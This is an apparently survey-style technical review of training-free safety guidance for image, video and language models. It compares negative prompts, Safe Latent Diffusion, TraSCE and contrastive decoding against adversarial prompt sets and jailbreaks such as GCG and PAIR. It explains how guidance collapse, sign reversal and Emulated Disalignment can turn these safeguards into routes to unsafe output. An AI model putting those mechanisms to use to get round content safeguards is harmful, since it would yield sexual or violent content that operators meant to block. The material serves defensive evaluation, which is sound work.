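Several of the same researchers tested the argument on 11 models in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023). They compared Stable Diffusion versions whose developers had filtered out sexual images to different degrees, testing each version without protection, with a negative prompt, and with Semantic Guidance, a related method that also gives the safety text its own term.

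| Share flagged, sexual prompts | No protection | Negative prompt | Semantic Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, unfiltered | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Version 2.0, most filtered | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Version 2.1, less filtered | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Filtering alone achieved little, while a safety text helped a great deal on every version, which supports the claim that filtering is no substitute for guidance. The results give no evidence that filtering weakens guidance, since both filtered versions did slightly better with a safety text than the unfiltered one. Schramowski and colleagues had also found that filtering and Safe Latent Diffusion worked best together. These versions do not show what complete removal would do, because the developers of version 2.0 filtered the images but not the data used to train its text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers. The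 model could therefore still interpret the words in the safety text.

The text encoder seems to matter a lot. MultiFusion uses the same image-generating network as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but has a more capable text encoder. Across all I2P prompts, it had the lowest rates of inappropriate images of all 11 models, at 0.06 with a negative prompt and 0.04 with Semantic Guidance. An encoder that represents the safety text more accurately provides a better direction to steer the image away from.

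The argument for keeping unsafe images in training is weaker for a company that publishes its weights than for one that keeps them private. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the guidance and produce unsafe content with the same knowledge that made the guidance work.

### Reversal and censorship

Schramowski and colleagues warn that the guidance can be reversed so that the model generates mainly unsafe content. This requires only changing a sign in the formula, with no training. An operator should therefore set the safety text, its strength and its sign on the server and not accept them from customer requests.

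The paper also warns that operators can use the same technique to censor. The method works on any concept the model has learned, so an operator could add "protest" to the safety text as easily as "cruelty". Users would find this hard to notice, because safety guidance returns an ordinary-looking picture with something missing, whereas a filter that blocks a request at least returns an error. The paper therefore urges everyone who uses the method to state openly which contents it suppresses. An operator can do this by publishing the safety text.

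Even a list written in good faith reflects someone's judgement. People and cultures differ on what is inappropriate, and the model's concept of it comes from whichever groups its training data represents.

### Results on newer image models

Later tests give a less favourable picture, even on the old model. Kim and colleagues applied Safe Latent Diffusion to CoPro, a different collection of prompts covering the same seven categories of harm. The average rate of inappropriate output fell from 0.223 to 0.170, a reduction of about a quarter, whereas the strong preset had cut it by two thirds on I2P. (Results against prompts designed to defeat the method are worse still, as the next section explains.)

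*Decoupled Safety Control* attributes part of the weakness to using the same safety text to define what to avoid, judge whether the current picture is unsafe, set the direction of the push and determine how long it lasts. The proposed method makes these decisions separately at each step, and it can suppress unwanted content, correct it more gently or make no extra change. Adding the method to Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the CoPro rate further, to 0.131.

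The presets do not carry over to Flux.1 dev, which predicts a velocity instead of noise. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, ran the I2P prompts on it and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected:

| Protection on Flux.1 dev | Exposed body parts |
|---|---|
| None | 605 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 362 |
| Negative prompt | 163 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 146 |

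The other presets had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues say this is because Flux's predictions for safe and unsafe texts differ very little late in generation, so a threshold on the difference no longer shows which parts need correcting.

Zhang and colleagues' method compares the predictions for "nudity" and "dressed" and corrects the picture only when it is moving towards "nudity". This tripled the time per image, from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. A negative prompt is much simpler and did nearly as well on this test, though Zhang and colleagues point out that it acts on every picture, including those that need no correction.

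They also tried to improve Safe Latent Diffusion with stronger settings. One set, with a threshold of 2, a momentum scale of 1 and a decay of 1.2, left 512 exposed body parts, more than Max did. They blame the high threshold, but the decay may also be a cause, since the momentum formula is only valid for a decay below 1. With these values, a push that would otherwise stay constant shrinks by a fifth of its original size at each step, reaches zero after five steps and then points towards the unsafe content. Raising a setting to increase safety can therefore reverse the protection, so software should reject values outside the valid range. Another set reduced the count to 218 but made the pictures blurry.

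The presets also work poorly in fast generators, which use only a few steps. With eight steps, the weak and medium presets would never apply any push, because their warm-ups last 15 and 10 steps. The strong preset would apply it only at the last step. With four steps, only Max would have any effect. Removing the warm-up doesn't fully solve this. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) explains that guidance normally relies on many small corrections adding up. With only a few steps, each correction is either too weak to work or strong enough to spoil the picture.

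Choi and Yoon tested this on an eight-step version of Flux with 79 prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards. Without protection, 51 prompts succeeded. With two recent guidance methods, 52 and 57 did, so neither helped. Their alternative uses an image detector to score the finished picture that the network's current prediction would lead to, then changes the prediction to lower that score. This reduced the number of successful prompts from 51 to 21, and from 56 to 12 on a four-step model. Timing mattered a great deal, since 46 prompts succeeded instead of 21 when they skipped the correction at the first of the eight steps.

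With a detector, protection depends less on how well the generator understands a safety text, but the operator needs a separate detector for each kind of content. Choi and Yoon note that a nudity detector does not guard against violence. Kim and colleagues also replace the text, but they steer the generator away from a stored set of unsafe images, 515 of them for nudity. This can catch content that no one thought to describe, but the operator has to collect and keep unsafe images.

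### Video

*Pulling The REINS* (2026) applies activation steering to video diffusion models by adding a single direction to the activations at a middle layer. The paper tests the method on nine models with 1.3 to 5 billion parameters. The direction is computed from examples labelled safe or unsafe, so the operator needs no list of forbidden concepts. The method redirects a harmful request to a related safe scene and adds almost no computing time.

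## Keeping negative prompts effective against adversarial prompts

Most I2P prompts came from people who were not trying to defeat a safeguard. Adversarial prompts are those that a person or a search program has built to get content that a safeguard suppresses, and many never name that content. Ring-A-Bell, a collection that researchers often use for testing, consists of prompts that a search program produced. Many read like strings of random words, yet an unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns most of the nudity prompts into nude pictures. They contain few words that a word filter would block. Adversarial prompts can also defeat a negative prompt, although it should work better than a word filter because it acts on the network's predictions instead of the user's wording.

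### Guidance collapse

A negative prompt pushes the picture along the difference between P, the prediction for the user's prompt, and Q, the prediction for the negative prompt. If an adversarial prompt makes P nearly equal to Q, the push almost disappears. The standard formula, Q + s × (P − Q), then leaves only Q, the prediction for the unwanted content. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse.

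Suppose each prediction is a single number, with 1.0 for the user's prompt and 0.8 for the operator's negative prompt. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the standard rule gives 0.8 + 7.5 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 2.3, well away from the unwanted 0.8. If the user's prompt also produces 0.8, the rule gives 0.8 + 7.5 × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0.8, and the software generates what the operator wanted to exclude.

Jain and colleagues measured the gap between P and Q at each generation step. The gap was below 1.0 in 39% of cases for Ring-A-Bell prompts and 10% for harmless ones. A small gap is a useful warning sign, but many attacks don't produce one at every step, and some harmless prompts also produce small gaps.

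Raising the guidance scale makes negative prompts less effective against adversarial prompts. The scale multiplies the difference between the model's predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt. If that difference is zero, changing the scale has no effect, and if it is small, a larger scale amplifies whatever remains of the attacker's prompt. On one Ring-A-Bell set, raising the scale from 7.5 to 20 increased the attack success rate against a negative prompt from 28.42% to 49.47%. The higher scale also made pictures for harmless captions less realistic.

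### A safer fallback

TraSCE, the method that Jain and colleagues propose, has two parts. The first changes one term in the formula:

guided prediction = N + s × (P − Q)

In the example, this anchored rule gives 0 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.5. If P falls to 0.8, the result is 0, which is the prediction for the empty prompt, so the software draws roughly what the model would draw with no prompt. That image is usually harmless, though this depends on what the model tends to produce unprompted. The rule also still has some effect at a guidance scale of 1.

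Safe Latent Diffusion has no such fallback, because its push shrinks as P and Q get closer. If they become identical and there is no momentum, only ordinary guidance remains (7.5 × 0.8 = 6.0), so the attacker's prompt has its full effect.

The second part deals with attacks that leave a small gap between P and Q, which the scale still multiplies. At each step, the software slightly adjusts the noisy picture to bring P and Q closer together. This deliberately completes the collapse, because under the anchored rule a complete collapse leads to the neutral prediction.

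Doing this to every picture would spoil harmless ones, so the software weights the adjustment by how small the gap already is:

weight = exp(−gap² / (2 × width²))

At a width of 1, the setting used for nudity, the weight is 0.61 for a gap of 1, 0.14 for a gap of 2 and 0.01 for a gap of 3. Jain and colleagues also tried an on/off switch that applied the anchored rule only when the gap was below a chosen cut-off. A high cut-off stopped nearly all attacks but damaged harmless pictures, while a low one let through up to 17.8% of attacks.

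### Results for TraSCE

The table shows attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each Ring-A-Bell set has 95 prompts, so one prompt is 1.05%. MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) and P4D (151) are other collections of adversarial prompts.

| Protection | Ring-A-Bell, longest prompts | Ring-A-Bell, shortest prompts | MMA-Diffusion | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.26% | 93.68% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
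| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 56.84% | 61.05% | 61.3% | 49.01% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 23.16% | 42.11% | 52.1% | 35.76% |
| Negative prompt | 17.89% | 34.74% | 44.44% | 24.0% |
| TraSCE | 1.05% | 2.10% | 16.6% | 3.97% |

The strong preset of Safe Latent Diffusion cut inappropriate images by two thirds on I2P but let through more than half of the Ring-A-Bell attacks. The medium preset gave no protection on the longest prompts, where 92.63% of attacks succeeded.

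Most of TraSCE's improvement comes from the anchored rule. On the longest prompts, that rule alone reduced the rate from 17.89% to 4.21%, and adding the localized correction reduced it to 1.05%. The correction also adds most of the extra time. An image took 5.45 seconds with a standard negative prompt, 6.80 with the anchored rule and 14.29 with both parts. An operator who finds the full method too slow can still get most of the benefit from the anchored rule alone, which takes about a quarter more time than a standard negative prompt.

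According to this explanation, completing the collapse under the standard rule should bring the unwanted content back, but adding the correction to that rule lowered the rate from 17.89% to 10.63%. The correction may also help in another way, perhaps because small changes to the picture disrupt a finely tuned attack.

Jain and colleagues repeated the tests on Flux.1 dev, where the rate on the longest Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 82.11% to 7.37%. On the ordinary I2P prompts, nudity detections fell from 605 to 10. Zhang and colleagues had reduced the same 605 detections to 163 with a plain negative prompt. Time per image rose from about 30 to 48 seconds.

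Flux.1 dev is guidance-distilled, so an operator must add the extra runs of the network that a negative prompt needs. For this reason, Nguyen and Patel (2025) argue in *CGCE* that safeguards should not depend on guidance. They train a small classifier on the text encoder's output. If the classifier detects an unwanted concept, the software adjusts that output until the concept is no longer detected, before generating the image. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on over 3,000 adversarial nudity prompts, but it also flagged 7% to 11% of harmless captions, depending on the text encoder. Users whose harmless prompts were flagged would get an image from an altered prompt without knowing it.

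### The cost of suppressing an object

When used to suppress nudity, TraSCE barely changed the quality scores for harmless pictures. Suppressing everyday objects affected other pictures more. Jain and colleagues suppressed ten kinds of object, including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks, one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then measured how accurately an image classifier recognised the object in each picture. Accuracy on the suppressed object fell from 78.2% to 0.06% on average, but accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 55.8%.

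Negative prompting itself causes nearly all of this damage. A plain negative prompt reduced accuracy on the other objects to 56.9%, and the suppressed object was still recognisable 19.4% of the time. Two methods that edit the model's weights left accuracy on the other objects at 78.5% and 79.8%, because they take a list of content to preserve. Weight editing is therefore better for removing a particular object, unless users can combine weighted prompts, which lets them restore it.

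### Adapting the strength at each step

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, calculate how strong the push should be from the picture's current state. At each step, their method estimates how far the unwanted concept is present by comparing two squared distances:

presence = (distance from P to N)² − (distance from P to Q)²

The score is high when the prompt strongly influences the picture and the prompt's prediction is close to that of the negative prompt. The full version also accounts for earlier steps and gives extra weight to an estimate of the finished picture. If the score is above a threshold, the software subtracts a multiple of Q − N from P, just large enough to bring the score down to the threshold. Otherwise it leaves P unchanged.

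Suppose we keep the earlier numbers, ignore the previous steps and set the threshold to 0. With P = 1.0, the presence is 1.0 − 0.04 = 0.96, and the correction moves P to 0.4, halfway between N and Q. In a complete collapse, with P = 0.8, the presence is 0.64 and P again moves to 0.4. For a harmless prompt with P = 0.1, the presence is 0.01 − 0.49 = −0.48, which is below the threshold, so P stays the same. The method still works in a complete collapse because it pushes along Q − N, which does not shrink when P approaches Q. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor above 1, which moves P past the halfway point.

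With Concept Removal Guidance, attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 1.1% to 2.1% of the time on the three Ring-A-Bell nudity sets, 2.6% on P4D and 16.4% on MMA-Diffusion. Harmless images also stayed closer to the unprotected model's output than with TraSCE or a fixed negative prompt. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, P4D attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time without protection, 13.9% with a fixed negative prompt and 6.0% with Concept Removal Guidance. Violence was harder to suppress, and 25% to 30% of attacks on version 1.4 still succeeded.

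These tests use fixed sets of prompts that researchers built before the new defences were developed. The P4D prompts, for example, targeted Safe Latent Diffusion and a concept erasure method. A low rate shows that known attacks no longer work, but someone with access to the protected system could search for new ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it.

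### Why the ranking changes with the test

Two teams tested some of the same methods on the same model with the longest Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, and got quite different results.

| Protection | Jain and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.26% | 89.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 23.16% | 68.5% |
| Negative prompt | 17.89% | 16.8% |
| TraSCE | 1.05% | 15.8% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | – | 2.1% |

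In the second test, TraSCE stopped only one more attack than a negative prompt did, and on a set of shorter prompts it stopped one fewer. This may be partly because the two teams define a negative prompt differently. Choi and colleagues subtract a fixed multiple of Q − N from P. If that multiple is 1, applying ordinary guidance to the result gives N + s × (P − Q), which is the anchored rule. Their negative prompt may therefore already include the more valuable half of TraSCE.

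This would not explain why TraSCE itself did so much worse. The teams used different negative texts and NudeNet settings. They may also have used different samplers, the procedures that turn each prediction into the next, less noisy picture. When Choi and colleagues changed the sampler, TraSCE's rate on P4D fell from 29.1% to 13.9%, while its rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 49.0% to 55.4%.

The ranking also depends on the kind of content. Jain and colleagues ran 750 Ring-A-Bell prompts for violence, of which 99.6% succeeded without protection. The rate was 94.8% with a negative prompt, 50.0% with TraSCE and 40.4% with the Max preset, which had done worse than a negative prompt on nudity. The negative prompt was only "violence, blood", which leaves out much of what people call violent. Max also changes harmless pictures a great deal, and a picture that has lost most of its content is less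 likely to contain recognisable violence. Jain and colleagues treat these figures as indicative because violence is hard to define and detect.

An operator therefore can't choose a method from a published ranking. The operator has to compare methods using their own model, sampler, negative text and detector, with separate results for each kind of content.

### Scoring pictures that come out wrong

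*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with detectors that answer only yes or no. If a safeguard ruins the picture, the detector finds nothing unsafe and counts the result as a success. The study instead used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to classify each picture as safe, a partial violation, a full violation or irrelevant. For nudity prompts, a picture is irrelevant if it contains no person. The model agreed with human judgements 82.6% of the time overall, ranging from 70.0% for harassment to 93.0% for sexual content.

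RECE edits the model's weights, and SAFREE removes the parts of the encoded prompt that point towards unsafe words. Their results on 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts show how much information a yes/no score can leave out.

| Protection | Safe or partial | Full violation | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 50.6% | 3.8% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 57.0% | 31.6% | 11.4% |
| RECE | 54.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
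| SAFREE | 83.5% | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Example-based spatial guidance | 96.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

A detector that looked only for full violations would give RECE a perfect score, although nearly half of its pictures contained no person. An operator who cares only about preventing harm would still count those pictures as successes. The criticism matters more for claims that a method is both safe and useful. It may apply to TraSCE, which Jain and colleagues say can produce less coherent images when a prompt is mostly random words. But Kil and colleagues tested neither TraSCE nor Concept Removal Guidance.

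Their own scoring has a weakness too, because it counts partial violations as successes. On self-harm prompts from I2P, their method's 58.3% success rate was made up of 10.0% fully safe pictures and 48.3% partial violations. The operator of a children's service would want to count partial violations as failures.

Example-based spatial guidance itself works from an editable collection of examples. The operator divides a broad concept into narrower groups, such as blood, weapons and fighting for violence. Each group has phrases for the unwanted content, phrases for a safe replacement and, optionally, sample images. During generation, the software does the following:

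- It compares the direction of P − N with the direction in which the unwanted concept would push the picture. If the two are similar enough, it starts correcting and continues until the picture is finished. In a guidance collapse the two directions nearly coincide, so an attack of that kind sets off the correction.
- It uses the network's attention, which links parts of the picture to parts of the text, to find the regions that match each group.
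- In each region, it pushes away from the unwanted content and towards the replacement, for example from "naked body" to "clothed body".

On the 60 prompts that Q16 had rated most inappropriate in each of the seven I2P categories, the average share of safe or partial pictures rose from 35.0% to 73.6%. It was still 69.8% with an unedited collection written by a language model, so the examples don't need much manual work. Metaphorical prompts for violence remained difficult on Stable Diffusion 3, where the share rose only from 0% to 23%.

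In the test, the method took 14.0 seconds per image, 5.3 times as long as unprotected generation, which took 2.6 seconds. Cutting the number of steps from 50 to 10 reduced the time to 2.8 seconds, with an average share of 60.2%.

### Negative prompts on a model with erased concepts

Adding a negative prompt to a model that has already had concepts erased seems a sensible way to combine safeguards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) distinguishes two ways of erasing concepts by changing weights: fine-tuning, which retrains the model gradually, and closed-form editing, which calculates the new weights directly. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025) tested the combination on DUO, a fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of unsafe and safe images.

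They erased nudity or violence from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at four strengths, then added either Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium preset or SAFREE. For three of their eight comparisons, the table shows the share of prompts that produced no detected violation (higher is better). The last column shows results for their remedy.

| Erased concept and strength | Erasure alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With SAFREE | With Safe Latent Diffusion and a learned embedding |
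|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, second strongest | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 97.9% |
| Nudity, second weakest | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 99.0% |
| Violence, weakest | 18.7% | 58.0% | 57.3% | 76.0% |

For nudity, adding a safeguard mostly made little difference, and in two cases SAFREE made things worse. But the paper's title is too sweeping, because both safeguards helped a great deal where violence had been only weakly erased.

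Shin and colleagues attribute the conflict to erasure fine-tuning, which teaches the model to ignore explicit terms such as "nudity" even though other inputs can still produce the content. In the earlier example, suppose erasure makes the prediction for the negative prompt equal to N, so Q = 0, while an adversarial prompt still produces P = 0.8. The anchored rule then gives 0 + 7.5 × 0.8 = 6.0, the same as with no negative prompt.

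Shin and colleagues' remedy is to find an input that still produces the unwanted content and use it as the negative prompt. They start with a set of harmful images and an embedding, which is the list of numbers a text encoder produces from text. They adjust the embedding until it helps the erased model predict the noise in those images, which takes about 15 minutes per model. They then use the embedding in place of the negative text.

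The improvement from 71.6% to 99.0% came without any change to the preset, which suggests that the text had been the weak point. However, the embedding made pictures less similar to those of the original model. The similarity score, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.74 with the ordinary text to 0.63 with the embedding.

The operator also has to collect harmful images and protect the embedding learned from them. The same inversion technique was first used to attack models with erased concepts, and Shin and colleagues found that the embedding produces a harmful image when used as an ordinary prompt on the original model. The embedding should stay on the server, where users can't read it or move it into the main prompt.

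SAFREE may depend on negative prompts more than it appears to. Nguyen and Patel found that its success on Stable Diffusion 3 relied heavily on the negative prompt in its set-up, and that it failed on Flux, which has none. They trace this to the text encoder, T5, which spreads the meaning of a word such as "naked" across neighbouring words, so removing that meaning from one word leaves it in the others. Operators who combine safeguards should therefore test them separately as well as together.

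### Editing activations inside the image generator

Another approach changes the network's activations during each prediction and leaves the guidance formula unchanged. Konovalova and colleagues subtract a steering vector from the activations. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces selected activations instead.

To prepare, they run the model on a prompt with the unwanted concept and on an unrelated prompt, and record the activations in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the picture separately. The software compares the two runs to identify the activations that matter more for the unwanted concept. During later generations, it overwrites only those activations with average values from the unrelated prompt. To suppress several concepts at once, it combines the sets of activations selected for each concept and averages the replacement values where the sets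 overlap.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NudeNet detected 6 exposed body parts across the I2P prompts, down from 665. Image quality on harmless captions improved slightly, with the Fréchet distance falling from 17.00 to 16.65, but the images matched their captions slightly less well.

Sun and colleagues also report an average attack success rate of 0.60% over seven sets of prompts, compared with 1.25% and 1.27% for the two best rivals, both of which require training. Their figure of 0.06% for P4D looks wrong, because that set has 151 prompts, and with one picture per prompt a single success would give 0.66%. If 0.06 is a fraction that should read 6%, the average is about 1.4%, and the method only matches its rivals.

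The replacement doesn't use a second prediction, so it could in principle protect distilled models that have no negative prompt. The reported experiments cover only Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary guidance.

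## Guiding a language model's word probabilities

Guidance carries over to text with little change. At each step, software computes the next-token probabilities twice, for instance with and without a safety instruction, and amplifies the difference before picking a token.

### The arithmetic

The software works on the logarithms of the probabilities, so the guidance formula becomes:

guided log probability = log N + s × (log P − log N)

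Here N is a token's probability without the instruction, P is its probability with the instruction, and s is the guidance scale. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers themselves, so the rule can also take this form:

guided score = N × (P ÷ N)^s

Dividing each score by the total turns the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose the reply to a harmful request can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure". Without a safety instruction, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.2 and "Sure" 0.8. With the instruction, "Sorry" has 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4. The instruction multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by 3 and that of "Sure" by 0.5. At a guidance scale of 2, the software squares these ratios and multiplies them by the original probabilities, giving scores of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Dividing by the total of 2.0 gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9.

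| Guidance scale | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04 |
| 0 (no instruction) | 0.20 |
| 1 (ordinary use of the instruction) | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 |

At a scale of −1, refusals become rarer than they were with no safety instruction at all.

Guidance can make rare words far too likely, a problem with no close parallel in images. If a stray word has a probability of 0.0001 without the instruction and 0.01 with it, its ratio is 100, and at a scale of 2 its score is 1.0. That would give it about a one-in-three chance of appearing, although its probability was no higher than 1% in either prediction. To prevent this, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), which applies guidance to system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model), adds a threshold that rules out words that are very unlikely under the normal prompt.

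### Guidance for following a prompt

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) brought the technique to ordinary language models. It needs no special training, because a language model can already continue text without the prompt. Negative prompts work the same way as in image generation.

At a guidance scale of 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of PaLM-540B, a far larger model. But its accuracy on TriviaQA quiz questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. On arithmetic problems that the models solved in written steps, accuracy improved at low scales but fell at high ones. Guidance also nearly doubled the computation. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that developers have not widely adopted guidance for running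 large language models, and the added computation may be why.

These experiments measured how well models follow prompts and answer questions. Safety research mostly uses a closely related method called contrastive decoding, which compares a model's predictions with those of a worse model or a worse prompt.

### Contrasting two models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on comments that people had rated toxic and another on harmless comments from the same collection. For each token, the software adds the difference between the two copies to the logits of an unmodified base model:

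guided logit = base + strength × (harmless copy − toxic copy)

They chose a strength of 2 after weighing the drop in toxicity against the loss of fluency. They then gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. The text also became somewhat less natural. Its perplexity, which is higher when another model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 25.5 to 32.4.

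Human raters noticed a smaller improvement. They judged the guided text less toxic only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. They compared single continuations, whereas the automatic score depended on the most toxic of 25.

Generating each token requires running three models, but the two fine-tuned copies can be much smaller than the base model. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one GPU were enough to reduce toxicity substantially. GPT-2 continues text and does not refuse requests, so over-refusal did not arise.

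It does arise with chatbots. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, contrasted a chatbot with a copy that they had trained to refuse. To train the copy, they asked the original model 36 harmful questions and kept only the answers that refused. Their rule uses probabilities instead of logarithms:

guided score = original + 3 × (copy − original)

With the earlier figures, "Sorry" scores 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.4 and "Sure" scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.4. Neither is a valid probability, but software that always takes the highest score still picks "Sorry". Software that samples at random must first handle the negative value. The method considers only tokens that both models rank highly, to avoid strange words.

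Xu and colleagues found that the strength mattered little once it reached 3. They applied the rule only to the first two tokens because the opening words largely determine whether a model complies. This kept the extra time per token to 3% on Llama 2 and 7% on Vicuna, a chatbot with weak safety training.

On Vicuna, the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends a computer-generated string to a request, fell from 100% to 4%. The rate for PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, fell from 88% to 4%. Helpfulness scores on ordinary tasks fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2. But ordinary tasks are a poor test of over-refusal, which mainly affects harmless questions that sound dangerous.

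The success rates are also too favourable because the judge only searched for refusal phrases. It counts a response as a refusal even if the model first refuses and then agrees to the harmful request, which happened in 31 of 250 responses. Most of the improvement was probably real, since GPT-4's rating of the harm in responses to GCG also fell from 4.7 to 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Guiding only two tokens leaves the rest of the answer to the original model. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports that some unprotected models also apologize and then comply. Its method reduces this behavior by mixing in a safer model's predictions as the answer continues. It can also combine models that split text into tokens differently, whereas DExperts and SafeDecoding need models that share a vocabulary.

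### Contrasting two prompts

An operator can also get two predictions from one model. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, run the model under its usual system prompt and again under a "reverse" prompt that tells it to be unhelpful and to ignore moral and legal limits. If R is a token's probability under the reverse prompt, the rule is:

guided score = log P − strength × log R

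They tried strengths from −0.5 to 1.1 on Alpaca-7B. Safety improved up to 0.7 and was worse at 1.1, and they chose 0.5 for written answers. A strength of 0.5 is equivalent to a guidance scale of 2 if the software always picks the highest-scoring token, because guidance at that scale, with R in place of N, gives 2 × log P − log R, which is twice the score above. A strength of 0.9 corresponds to a scale of 10, and as the strength approaches 1, the equivalent scale grows without limit. An operator who uses a value from one method in the other without converting it could ruin the output.

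On Alpaca-13B, the share of harmful questions that received a safe answer rose from 71.5% to 85.0% in one test and from 60.3% to 74.3% in another. General knowledge scores barely changed. The method runs the model twice for every token. The improvement was larger when the reverse prompt made the model behave worse, so a model that ignores such prompts may leave little to subtract. On Qwen-chat-7B, which already had safety training, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about responsible behaviour rose by only 0.06 percentage points.

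Other methods change what the software compares. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) replaces handwritten prompts with automatically optimised ones, one protective and one harmful, which takes a few minutes on a GPU for each model. For models that read images, *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) compares predictions for the real image with those for a neutralised version. This can make refusals more likely for risky scenes and less likely for harmless ones.

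In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) deliberately reversed the sign of the guidance to reduce over-refusal. Their method, Self-CD, compares the model's predictions with and without an emphasis on safety, then subtracts the difference. They reported 20% fewer refusals on average and almost no effect on safety.

A later test found a larger effect on safety. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran Self-CD on three newer models with the harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Self-CD lowered the models' refusal rates from 99–100% to 85–90%.

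### The same method on different models

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ROSE and Self-CD against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals. It also measured how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each cell gives the share of attacks stopped, then the share of harmless requests refused.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
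|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% / 5.6% | 41.4% / 5.0% | 30.3% / 13.7% |
| ROSE | 79.9% / 9.5% | 45.0% / 3.0% | 50.9% / 18.3% |
| Self-CD | 55.0% / 6.3% | 37.6% / 4.0% | 31.6% / 14.8% |

ROSE more than doubled the share of attacks stopped on Llama 3.1 but hardly helped on Qwen2.5. Self-CD, which Shi and colleagues designed to reduce refusals, slightly increased refusals of harmless requests on two of the three models. An operator therefore can't assume that a contrast will work as intended on an untested model, where it could even have the opposite effect.

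Both methods also generated text more slowly than Dang and colleagues' own defence, which rescales one layer's changes to the activations. That defence stopped 89% to 98% of the attacks and kept 94% of the normal speed on Llama 3.1. The researchers have not yet tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

### Choosing the sign for each request

Always strengthening refusals makes a model refuse more harmless requests, while always weakening them makes it answer more harmful ones. Qi and colleagues measured both effects and proposed AdaCD, a method that chooses whether to strengthen or weaken refusals as the model generates its answer. The table shows their results averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

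| Treatment of the refusal signal | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always add | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtract | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.6% |

The harmless requests came from collections meant to provoke over-refusal, so the rates would be lower in everyday use.

To find the refusal signal, AdaCD compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" It adds the signal only if both of these conditions hold:

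- The most likely token under that prompt is also the most likely token without it.
- The model is at least 0.9 times as confident in its top token without the prompt as with it.

Otherwise, AdaCD subtracts the signal, using a strength of 4.5 whether it adds or subtracts. It does this only for the early tokens, so it adds 2% to 5% to the time per token, while Self-CD roughly doubles that time.

The rule strengthens a refusal only if the model was already likely to open with one. When a jailbreak works, the model's most likely opening is something like "Sure", so the rule would subtract the refusal signal and help the attacker. These results would not reveal that weakness, because Qi and colleagues used plain harmful requests, nearly all of which the models already refused. An operator should test AdaCD against jailbreaks before relying on it.

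### When users can read the probabilities

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the difference between a safety-trained model and its base version can be reversed to make output less safe, and that the reversed signal was mostly stronger for safer models. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by training the model to be safer. Someone who can read the full token probabilities can see part of what safety training changed, even if the model refuses every harmful request.

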